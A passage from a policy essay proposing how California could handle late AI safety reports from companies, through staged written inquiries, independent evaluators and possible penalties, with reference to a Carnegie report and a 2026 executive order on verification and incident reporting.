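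Consultation can be enough when someone can check the answers. Inspectors could check them in South Korea, but the United States had no comparable way to check Soviet replies about Sverdlovsk. Anyone who asks an AI company about a late report will need a deadline for the answer and a way to check whether the answer is true.

California has few options between doing nothing and suing, and a lawsuit would be excessive for a system card that was a week late. The state could instead publish a fixed sequence of steps. An official would send a written question within a week of the lapse and publish the question and the date of the reply. A company that did not answer within a month would have to show its evidence to an independent evaluator. If the company refused, the attorney general would consider a penalty. The first step would take little effort and would give an honest company a chance to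 explain. The state would probably need new legal powers to demand the evidence.

Ziosi and others argue in a Carnegie Endowment report that California's early choices will shape how it manages AI risk for years, particularly which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks must be, and how to triage information about incidents, or decide which reports need attention first. For late reports, triage could mean a routine reminder for a company with a good record and a same-day call to one whose account conflicts with outside evidence. Contributors to the Carnegie report have since joined both the state government and AI companies, with one now at California's Office of Emergency Services, another at Anthropic and an adviser at OpenAI. They know the subject well, but the state should also seek advice from people with no stake in how strict the rules are.

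In September 2026, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend policies by 16 November on mandatory verification, embedded auditors and wider incident reporting. New California laws usually take effect the following January, and Moses notes that an earlier start would need a two-thirds vote or another special procedure. Officials can write to a company about a late document without waiting for new policies or laws.
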